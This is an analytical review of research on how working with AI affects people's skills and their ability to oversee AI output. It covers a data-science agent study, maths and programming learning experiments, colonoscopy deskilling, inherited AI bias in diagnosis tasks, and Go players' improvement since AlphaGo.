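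Most of these experiments compare people who are doing a task with people who are watching it at that moment, so they are better evidence about how to divide the work than about how to train someone. In one exception from Gawron's review, 30 maritime studies students diagnosed faults with one of two support systems. Both systems gave the same advice, but one diagnosed the fault automatically, while the other required the student to enter values from the affected parts of the ship. Students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed both systems, students who had entered the values themselves approached problems in a more structured way. Doing even a small part of the work may therefore teach something that reading the result does not.

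Some evidence also suggests that people can learn to judge their own errors by watching. *On the Cognitive Basis of Observational Learning* describes an experiment in which some people practised a movement and others watched someone practise it. The watchers later estimated their own errors as well as the people who had practised. In a second experiment, the person practising received misleading feedback, and both performers and observers developed a biased sense of error, so doing the task did not protect the performers from the effects of wrong feedback.

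The two sets of results may be compatible. The observers in the movement experiments watched a learner make mistakes, find out about them and try to correct them. Kessel and Wickens's monitors watched an autopilot that usually worked. An overseer who reads polished AI drafts is more like the monitors. Watching a skilled lawyer take apart a bad draft might be much better training than approving many good ones.

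None of this can replace an experiment with realistic AI output. For example, one group of trainees could draft contracts while another spent the same hours checking AI drafts. Both groups would then look for known errors in new AI drafts. The next best option is to observe people with different amounts of experience supervising an AI on a realistic task.

### Twenty professionals and a data-science agent

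Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, recruited 20 people at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave their company. They used an AI agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to think aloud while working. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, in which candidates had several days to complete it without AI.

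The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions mentioned, so participants had to invent a substitute. The agent tended to do this in a way that made the result worthless. Suppose the agent counts everyone with few meetings and few emails as having left, then trains a model to predict who left from their meetings and emails. The model will be right more than 90% of the time because it only has to reproduce the agent's rule, but that accuracy doesn't show whether it can predict who will actually resign. Data scientists call this problem label leakage.

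Ma and colleagues divided the participants into eight experts and 12 novices by their self-rated experience and confidence in data science. Experts more often broke the problem into parts, explored the data and questioned the agent's choices. Novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted its output. Half of the novices finished with a program that ran from start to end and produced example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But when the researchers asked participants afterwards how their model worked, experts scored an average of 51% and novices 22%.

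Participants who understood their work well had completed 30% of the required output on average, compared with 76% for the others. Two novice designers produced everything the task required but scored zero on understanding, while one expert data scientist understood everything and had completed an eighth of the task.

Ma and colleagues conclude that participants who delegated more finished more but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. Graders gave experts' notebooks 59% for validity and novices' 50%. Participants with high understanding scored 62% and those with low understanding 51%, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group. It would be safer to say that delegating helped people finish more work without improving its quality, and left them less able to judge its quality.

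Experience also did not reliably protect people from mistakes. Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of the models contained label leakage. None of those 11 people noticed, although four were experts. Only two participants in the study recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them had handed the work to three additional agents and ran out of time before looking at the result.

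AI checks were not a reliable substitute. Two novices had agents review the work, and both ended with complete notebooks containing leakage that nobody had caught. The researchers used an OpenAI model to suggest grades for the notebooks, and human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly because it had missed label leakage. The OpenAI model had therefore overlooked some of the mistakes made by another company's model.

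After the main task, participants spent 30 minutes without AI, improving a flawed plan and criticising a flawed notebook. Seventy percent noticed that the analysis wrongly left out employees who hadn't adopted the tool it was supposed to study. But nobody noticed that the notebook reported correlations near zero, such as −0.005, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. A reader can find that error without any skill at building models, by comparing the text with the number above it. Years of doing data science had apparently not taught the experts to make that comparison routinely, so people may need to learn both to do the work and, separately, to check it.

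The participants' own accounts did not reliably reflect how closely they supervised the agent. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. Some experts overstated their involvement and others understated it. If an employer asks reviewers how carefully they review, the least experienced may therefore overstate their care the most.

All of this evidence comes from one company, one task and half an hour of work, and Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Participants had also chosen their own professions. Data scientists may differ from designers in ways that drew them to the job, and those differences could also make them better at spotting leakage.

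### How much doing different tasks require

Oversight consists of several tasks, and whether overseers must be able to do the work depends on the task. The table sorts these tasks from least to most dependent on experience doing the work. The placement of the top and bottom rows follows almost entirely from the nature of those tasks, but the order of the rows in between is a judgment based on little evidence.

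| Oversight task | Example | Experience of doing that it appears to require |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming an answer that brings its own proof | Multiplying 83 by 97; running a proof checker | Almost none, if someone competent has stated the problem correctly |
| Confirming a fault that someone else has pointed out | Deciding whether two clauses really conflict | Little; knowledge of the subject may be enough |
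| Looking for known kinds of fault | Searching a short program for a logical mistake | Some; separate training in checking looks feasible |
| Comparing claims with the evidence for them | Noticing that a correlation of −0.005 is not negative in any useful sense | Some, but experience of doing is clearly not enough |
| Noticing what is missing, or that the whole approach is wrong | Label leakage; an absent clause about leaked patient records | A good deal, probably including recent practice |
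| Taking over when the system fails | Finishing an operation after the robot stops | The ability to do the work, under pressure |

Most jobs that involve approving AI output combine several of these tasks. A programmer who reviews changes to a payment system can run the tests without having written one, and can learn a list of common security faults from a course. But the programmer also has to consider what the tests don't cover, and may have to repair the system when it fails and the AI can't find the reason. Training has to prepare people for the hardest of these tasks. A company could reduce the training beginners need by having them only confirm faults that others have found, and leaving the search for what is missing to people with practical experience, but it would still need a way for people to gain that experience.

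## What people can do once AI help is removed

Trainees might gain practical experience by working with an AI. To test this, researchers have some people practise with AI and others without it, then have everyone work without AI. Those who had practised with AI sometimes did worse than the others, sometimes better and sometimes about the same.

### Answers on demand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. One group practised maths with a GPT-4 chatbot that would give them answers, another used a chatbot that withheld answers and gave teacher-designed hints, and the rest had no AI. According to *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026), the answer-giving chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving one by 127%. On a later exam without AI, pupils who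 had used the answer-giving chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. Those who had used the hint-giving chatbot did about as well as pupils who had practised without AI.

The 17% drop in scores was small compared with how much scores varied between pupils. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the loss at 0.19 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil with the open chatbot would still have beaten about 42% of the pupils without AI. The other chatbot's hints more than doubled practice scores and prevented the loss, but pupils learned no more than they would have without it.

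People can do worse on their own after only minutes of AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults recruited online solve fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some could ask GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". After 12 problems the AI was removed without warning, and everyone tried three more alone. People who had practised with the AI solved 57% of these, while the others solved 74%.

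That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. The AI group therefore probably kept some weak members, while similar people in the other group were excluded. In a second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test without AI, and the gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71% and the other group 77%. In a third, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% and 89%.

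Participants who lost the AI may have done worse partly because they tried less hard. They could skip problems, and they skipped more than those who had never had the AI: 20% against 11% in the first experiment, 10% against 7% in the second (a difference that could be chance), and 8% against 1% in the third. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, this would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. Pay didn't depend on right answers, so participants had little reason to persist, whereas a professional overseer would have more. But even a skilled overseer will miss a fault if they give up looking for it.

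Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, on material that most adults had learned at school. Their experiments therefore show how brief AI help affects the next few minutes of work, but not whether the effect lasts or grows.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They tested skills close to those an overseer needs. InfoQ (2026) reports that all the engineers had used Python weekly for at least a year but none knew Trio. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. The engineers completed two programming tasks and then took a quiz.

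The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. If scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer who worked without AI would have outscored about 77% of the AI group. The AI group finished its tasks only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. Anthropic, where the research was done, says the quiz focused on finding faults, reading code and understanding concepts because these seemed most important for overseeing AI-written code. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. People who write code by hand presumably make more mistakes and so get more practice at working out what went wrong.

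The experiment was small and covered one library in one session. Engineers who work with Trio for months might catch up, with or without AI. But an overseer who approves a change in an unfamiliar part of a system may have had no more preparation than these participants.

### People choose how they use AI

In these experiments, people who asked for answers generally did worse afterwards than people who asked for hints or explanations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that Shen and Tamkin's results don't establish that asking for explanations protects against the loss. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the AI, so the average difference between the groups shows the AI's effect. But those who had the AI chose how to use it, and people who ask for explanations may be more able or more curious to begin with.

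The second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much such choices can distort a comparison:

| How people in the AI group said they used it | Share of the AI group | Later problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

People who never had access to AI solved 77% of the problems. Those who had access but didn't use it practised in much the same way, yet they solved 89%. The AI can't have caused that difference, so people who ignore a chatbot must differ from the average participant in some other way. By the same reasoning, people who asked for answers may have been less skilled or less interested from the start. All the groups did about equally well on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems. Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

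A better method is to randomly assign people to be steered towards a particular way of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this. In four of them, steering people away from just getting answers raised their later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is the experiment with Turkish pupils, which randomly assigned who got a chatbot that gave hints. The largest effect came from giving students a structured sequence of prompts for reviewing construction engineering. Those students did much better than students who used only lecture slides, while students who used the AI without guidance did about as well as the slides group.

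Steering how people used AI didn't help in the two other experiments. Programming students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. Language learners given written advice on using ChatGPT to learn pasted in fewer questions but did no better on the exam. So the way people use AI does affect how much they learn, but changing their behaviour doesn't always change the outcome. Issuing guidelines to trainees would be the cheapest way for a company to steer them, but it may be one of the least effective.

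### When the chatbot mostly explains

The most careful evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn comes from an experiment by Contractor and Reyes. In 2025 they gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the students were allowed to use any AI, and about 70% of that half did. Supervisors watched the students. The students then took a test without AI and another about a week later.

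Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the immediate test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. The later gain is less certain because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. The immediate gain may be somewhat inflated because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. When the researchers left out everyone who admitted to this, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the later session.

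Both groups spent about the same time on the assignment, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Most students with AI asked it to explain things. The few who only had it write for them handed in highly rated essays, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had AI. This is weak evidence on its own because the group was small and chose to use AI this way, but it agrees with most of the experiments that randomly assigned how people used AI.

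The average result across experiments is more favourable than the results of the best-known ones. Contractor and Reyes reviewed 14 randomised studies that compared students with and without AI, then tested both groups without it. On average, students who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. Many of these studies used systems designed for teaching or had teachers organise the sessions. The review excluded working professionals.

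Several of the 14 studies found no real difference. In one, 69 children and teenagers learned to program in Python over ten sessions, some with OpenAI's Codex, which writes code on request. Codex greatly improved their work during training, but both groups did about equally well when tested without it. A week later, the Codex group may have been slightly better at modifying code. In another study, 275 programming students in Munich worked for 90 minutes with ChatGPT, with a specially designed AI tutor, or alone. Both AIs improved the work students handed in but didn't affect how much they knew afterwards.

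These results suggest that answers on demand don't always harm learning. Codex writes whole pieces of code, as the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment could, yet the children who used it did no worse than the others. The children had ten sessions to make sense of its code, while the engineers in that experiment had one session with their assistant.

### Months and years of use

Most of these experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks, but an overseer might train with AI for years. For longer periods, researchers mostly have to rely on records of what people chose to do.

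Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. To see whether AI changed how students worked, they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. High-school students showed a similar decline, and ten-year-olds showed none. No such decline appeared in supervised placement tests, where students couldn't easily use AI.

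The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. By the end of the period, the odds of a correct answer on word problems had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. For example, a student who would have got 60% of the word problems right would get about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, so a college that looked only at those results would have concluded that its students had improved.

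The estimated loss is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%, and the researchers did not observe who used AI. A general decline in reading skills could also have made word problems harder, with AI use explaining the rise on unsupervised tests. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, though it's not obvious which result would have benefited the company. Still, the timing and the effect of supervision make AI a likely cause of at least the faster work.

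Strömberg and colleagues (2026) studied secondary pupils in China and also found lower exam scores among those who used AI. As Contractor and Reyes summarise it, the loss was concentrated among pupils who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users scored the same on exams. Again, pupils who rush may differ in other ways from those who don't. But the pattern suggests that the effect of AI depends on whether it shortens the time a person spends thinking about the problem.

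Longer use of AI doesn't have to cause harm. In one of the 14 randomised studies, 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone either continued as usual or used Google's Gemini in a tutoring mode for half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test without AI. Their teachers had set aside lesson time for working with the AI, so pupils couldn't use it to finish early and leave.

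### Experienced doctors on days without AI

Everyone described so far was still learning, but the most widely cited evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor watches. These tools help doctors find more adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when using such a tool and in 40.4% without it.

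Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors in Poland performed colonoscopies without an AI tool that was available to them only on some days. Each doctor had already performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived. In the three months after, the rate in colonoscopies without the tool was 22.4%, about a fifth lower.

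Such a comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. Patients who had colonoscopies without AI after its introduction may have been healthier than earlier patients, for example if clinics sent people at higher risk to the rooms that had the tool. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. The review, which appeared in October 2026, still describes the evidence of lost skill in colonoscopy as coming from one before-and-after study. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, also told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

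If the decline is real, three months seems too short for such experienced doctors to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggested that doctors who are used to the tool become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. Such a change would resemble the extra skipping in the fractions experiments. If they are right, the doctors might recover quickly once they know they have to look for themselves, whereas a doctor who had never learned to recognise an adenoma would need much longer.

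Knowledge can also fade when people go long enough without practice. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Medical trainees who did better

Evidence from doctors who trained with the same kind of colonoscopy tool points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) followed six new endoscopists in Poland, three of whom had trained with AI. Each then performed 1,000 colonoscopies without it. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. Those who had trained with AI also spent about a minute longer examining the bowel as they withdrew the scope, perhaps because the tool's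 frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. However, more than a third of the timing data was missing.

The study covers 6,000 patients, but it compares two groups of three doctors, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which detection rates among trainees ranged from 14% to 36% and did not improve after training. With differences that large between individuals, one unusually good doctor could account for much of the gap between the groups.

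Randomised trials could settle whether doctors who train with AI become competent without it, but so far they have measured only the immediate benefit of having AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five trials with 3,158 patients and found that inexperienced doctors detected adenomas in about seven more patients per hundred when they had AI. None of the trials tested the doctors afterwards without it. Altal and colleagues call the effect on later independent competence the most important question this research leaves unanswered. The trials therefore neither support nor contradict the results from the six Polish endoscopists.

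Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, taught 24 surgical trainees to close wounds in pig kidneys with a surgical robot. Half of the trainees, chosen at random, practiced with an AI-drawn line on the screen that showed where an expert would move the instrument next. The first, fifth and tenth attempts were tests, which everyone did without the line.

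In the last test, the guided group did better than the other group on six of eight measures. On average they took 310 seconds, compared with 383 for the other group, and the largest gap they left in the wound was 3.5 millimetres, compared with 5.3. The number of failed stitching attempts did not clearly differ. Even with the line on the screen, trainees had to make every movement themselves, so the AI couldn't do the work for them the way a chatbot can solve a fraction problem.

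The final test came two days after the last guided practice, which may be too soon. In the 1968 joystick experiment, the early benefit of physical guidance had reversed six weeks later. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that only a delayed test could show lasting learning. In a questionnaire, the guided trainees gave a relatively low rating for how much their dependence on the line had decreased.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. The average score out of 100 was 52 for those who learned with a computer aid, 54 for those taught by an expert, and 38 for those who studied alone. The review's summary doesn't specify whether the first group still had the aid during the final test. If they did, their score is little evidence of what they had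 learned. In either case, groups of about four people can support only a tentative conclusion.

### Learning on the job

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Tsipursky reports that agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with it, and that newer and less skilled agents benefited most. When the system failed and agents had to work without suggestions, those who had been using it kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the company's best performers.

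This evidence comes from ordinary work and covers a longer period than most experiments. However, the outages were not a planned test, and the result comes from one company. The work also gives faster feedback than most oversight. A customer who gets a bad reply usually complains within a minute, so an agent soon learns which suggestions work. A programmer who approves a faulty change may not discover the fault for months, and may never trace it to that change.

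Research on more specialised work is scarce. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used AI to help with drafting. Senior lawyers later did better without AI than they otherwise would have, but junior lawyers did not. This is the opposite of the pattern in customer support, where inexperienced people gained most. A possible explanation is that a senior lawyer can tell why a draft is good and remember the reason, whereas a junior lawyer sees only finished text. Customer support replies, by contrast, are short enough for a beginner to understand.

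### What separates loss from gain

The studies differ in how much work the AI left for people to do, and in how soon they had to manage without it.

| Study | What people still did when they had AI | When they worked without it | How they did, compared with people without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Chose between copying an answer and working it out | Exam after the practice period | Worse |
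| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | Worked out the answer from hints | Exam after the practice period | About the same |
| Liu and colleagues | Chose between copying an answer and working it out | Immediately | Worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | Chose between delegating the code and trying to understand it | Straight after the tasks | Worse, especially at finding faults |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly read, searched and wrote, for the same time as the others | Immediately and a week later | Better, with less certainty after a week |
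| Zhou and colleagues | Made every movement | Two days after the last practice | Better on most measures |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Moved the camera and judged each marked spot | First 1,000 procedures after training | Better, but with only three doctors in each group |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Moved the camera and judged each marked spot | Days without the tool, within three months | Worse than their own earlier results |
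| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Used or revised a suggested reply and saw the customer's reaction | During outages | Better |

Once AI help was removed, people tended to do worse if they had been able to get a finished answer without thinking, and better if the AI had explained or pointed something out while they still did the task. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, also distinguishes between using AI and letting it replace one's own reasoning. The experiments that randomly steered people toward different ways of using AI mostly support this explanation, so the evidence isn't limited to comparisons between people who chose how to use it.

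How people use the time AI saves them is also a factor. The Middlebury students couldn't leave early, so they used that time to read more. The students on ALEKS could finish sooner, and apparently did. Workplaces are usually more like ALEKS in this respect, because employers who buy an AI system expect people to use the saved time to produce more. A trainee may therefore learn less from the same chatbot at work than in an experiment with a fixed study period.

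Neither explanation accounts for the two colonoscopy studies, in which doctors had the same kind of help but the results were opposite. Perhaps the marks on the screen showed trainees what to look for, while experienced doctors already knew this and only became less attentive. That would fit the expertise reversal effect. But the patent lawyers showed the reverse pattern, so experience alone doesn't predict who benefits. Both colonoscopy studies also have weak designs, and one of them may be wrong.

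The type of test matters too. The students who gained from AI at Middlebury mainly had to remember and explain facts, which a chatbot is good at presenting. Overseers have to find faults, and few of these studies measured that skill separately. Shen and Tamkin did, and people who had learned with AI were furthest behind on it.

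## Whether learners take on the AI's mistakes

Trainees who do worse on a test without AI may simply have learned less. To find out whether they also repeat the AI's mistakes, researchers have to know in advance which cases the AI gets wrong, test the trainees without it, and count their errors on those cases separately.

Taking the AI away distinguishes inherited error from automation bias, because only inherited error persists. For the same reason, reviewing a case without the AI can fix a mistake due to automation bias but not an inherited error.

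### An AI that is always wrong in the same place

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a square of dark and light cells, and whichever colour was in the majority showed whether the tissue was diseased or healthy. Everyone learned and practised this rule first. Some participants then saw an AI's verdict above each picture. The researchers had scripted the verdicts to be right for every mixture except 40% dark and 60% light cells, for which they were always wrong.

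In the first experiment, 169 students judged 60 samples, including ten of these 40/60 samples. Those with the AI got 2.2 of the ten wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it, which shows automation bias. A second experiment, with 199 people online, added a phase in which everyone worked without the AI. People misjudged 35% of the 40/60 samples while they had the AI. They still misjudged 18% after it was removed, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In a third experiment, with 197 people, the rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards, a drop that could be due to chance.

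The third experiment also tested whether practising alone first would protect people. Half of the participants judged 40 samples without the AI and got only 7% of the 40/60 samples wrong. With the AI, their error rate rose to 37%. A short spell of unaided practice therefore didn't prevent automation bias, though years of it might work better. The experiment ended there, so it doesn't show whether these people would have kept making the mistake afterwards.

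Many participants followed the AI even though they knew it was fallible. In the third experiment, 81% said they had noticed mistakes in its recommendations.

### Eighty-six medical students

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the test with 86 first-year and third-year medical students. After the practice round, they randomly assigned half the students to work with the AI. In the first phase, the students judged 60 samples. The AI was right on 50 and wrong on the ten 40/60 samples. In the second phase, everyone judged 25 new samples alone. Five were exactly half dark and half light, so they had no right answer. The students received no feedback in either phase.

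| Type of sample | Students with the AI, first phase | Students without it, first phase | Students who had used the AI, second phase | Students who had never used it, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/60, where the AI was always wrong: errors | 35% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| All others with a right answer: errors | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Half and half: chose the AI's mistaken label | not shown | not shown | 76% | 39% |

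The students who had used the AI kept most of its mistake. They also still did slightly better than the others wherever the AI had been right.

The students' answers on the half-and-half samples suggest that they had learned a rule rather than a set of answers. The AI behaved as if the cutoff between the two diagnoses was between 30% and 40% dark cells, instead of at 50%. A student who had learned that cutoff would misjudge the 40/60 samples and also give the half-and-half samples the AI's mistaken label, even though the AI had never judged a half-and-half sample. The researchers had told everyone the correct rule at the start, and the students had just shown that they could apply it.

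### How a good score can hide an inherited error

Twenty of the samples in the second phase had a right answer. Based on the error rates in the table, students who had used the AI got about 93.5% of them right, and the others about 98%. The gap would be wider in overseeing the AI. It would have been wrong on five of the 20 samples, and the first group would have missed 26% of its errors, compared with 1% for the second. The formula given earlier for two judges' errors gives a correlation with the AI's errors of about 0.46 for the first group and close to zero for the second.

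Even the difference in scores depends on the mix of cases in the exam. A quarter of these samples were of the type the AI got wrong. If only one in 50 had been, the students who had used the AI would have scored about 99.5%, despite the inherited error, and the others still about 98%. With these error rates, the AI-trained group scores higher whenever the AI's weak spot makes up less than about 7% of the cases, though the exact figure is uncertain because the published rates are rounded. A good AI tool's weak spots will often be rare, so an exam with a realistic mix of cases may be a poor way to find inherited errors.

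### How far the result reaches

The task was artificial, and the AI made only one kind of mistake. Vicente and colleagues argue that the effect could be stronger in real diagnosis, where the AI's errors are harder to spot. It could also be weaker, because real trainees have teachers and textbooks and sometimes learn what happened to the patient, while the students in the experiment had nothing to correct them.

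The second phase also followed directly after the first. Vicente and Matute considered that their participants might have learned nothing from the AI and just needed time to start looking carefully again. In their second experiment, errors fell sharply as soon as the AI was gone, which fits that explanation. The answers to half-and-half samples fit it less well, because carelessness alone would not push people towards the AI's label. Vicente and colleagues recommend a test some weeks later, which would settle the question.

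Participants also varied widely around these averages. In the third of the 2023 experiments, those who had used the AI later misjudged an average of 33% of the 40/60 samples, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. With a spread that wide, some people must have got at least three-quarters of the samples wrong, while others got nearly all of them right. It would be useful to know what protected the people who made few mistakes.

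### Answering before the AI does

All of these experiments come from one group of researchers and use the same task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a similar effect with different tasks, in experiments where people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

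The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were unreliable. If the answers had nothing to do with the faces but 53% of them happened to be "sad", a model would match them most often by always answering "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained a model on random answers with that imbalance, it always answered "sad". When they trained one on accurate answers with the same imbalance, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

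Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they answered, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Their initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last. They could not have copied these initial answers, because they saw the classifier's answer to each set only afterwards. The classifier had learned a small bias from people and amplified it, and these participants then picked up the bias from the classifier.

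When the second opinion came from other people, participants' initial answers did not drift. They did drift, though less than with a known AI, when participants believed that the classifier was a person or that other people's answers came from an AI. Both the AI's answers and its reputation therefore seem to contribute to the drift. An AI may pass on its bias more effectively than a human colleague with a milder bias, partly because the AI's answers vary less.

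In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. People who worked only with that algorithm came to overestimate by 5 points. People who worked only with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error by about 3.6 points. In a version where participants worked with several algorithms, they thought the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

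These tasks don't quite measure inherited error, because the AI was still taking part. An experiment with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, comes closer. When asked for a financial manager, the program produced a white man 85% of the time. After looking at these pictures, people were more likely than before to pick a white man as the probable financial manager from a line-up of real faces, while people who had looked at abstract patterns were not.

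The drift in people's initial answers is direct evidence that judge-first procedures don't protect overseers from what the AI's earlier answers have taught them.

### Warnings and corrections

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the tissue task to test whether telling people that the AI makes mistakes would protect them. Of 175 students, some were told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing. After the AI was gone, the three groups misjudged 7%, 13% and 19%, respectively, of the samples it had always got wrong, but these differences could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the later error rate from about 28% to 14%.

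The third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that never had the AI. While the AI was on, the warning made almost no difference, with error rates of 32% with the warning and 35% without it. Once the AI was off, the rates were 15% and 24%, compared with 6% for the group that never had it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced inherited error, because only the unwarned group still did reliably worse than the group without the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other. The results leaned in the same direction in all three experiments, so a warning probably helps a little. In the first two, however, it did not clearly stop people from extending the AI's mistake to half-and-half samples.

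Perhaps the warnings had so little effect because people already knew what was in them. Both groups in the third experiment estimated that the AI was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. Knowing an AI's error rate isn't enough to identify which cases it gets wrong.

Correcting each mistake as it occurs would show learners which of the AI's answers were wrong. In research on flawed worked examples, learners benefited more when they explained the error or received an explanation. That makes correction more promising than a general warning, but it requires someone who already knows which answers are wrong. A hospital can provide such corrections for old scans where later tests established the correct diagnosis. This is much harder to do for a new kind of fault in AI-written code that nobody has discovered yet.

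### What happened to Go players

Learning from an AI can also make people much better at what they do. The best-documented case is that of professional players of Go, a board game about surrounding territory with stones. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players, and by 2017 professionals could study with programs that played better than any person.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used the superhuman program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best move KataGo could find. By this measure, the quality of play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and rose substantially afterward.

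Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of this. About 60% of players' moves differed from KataGo's preferred move, and those moves improved too. Play also improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves that nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line and a memorised sequence would no longer help.

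Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on Shin and colleagues' quality index. Afterwards, the gap was only 0.09 points.

Players who make more new moves have not necessarily become more varied, since they could all have changed their play in the same way. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, reports that players' moves matched the AI's preferred moves far more often after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Since 2016, professionals have kept more of the board unsettled and connected, which brings their games closer to those of the programs, but this increase began around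 2008. Professionals have not become more like the programs in simpler habits, such as how far they play from the previous move.

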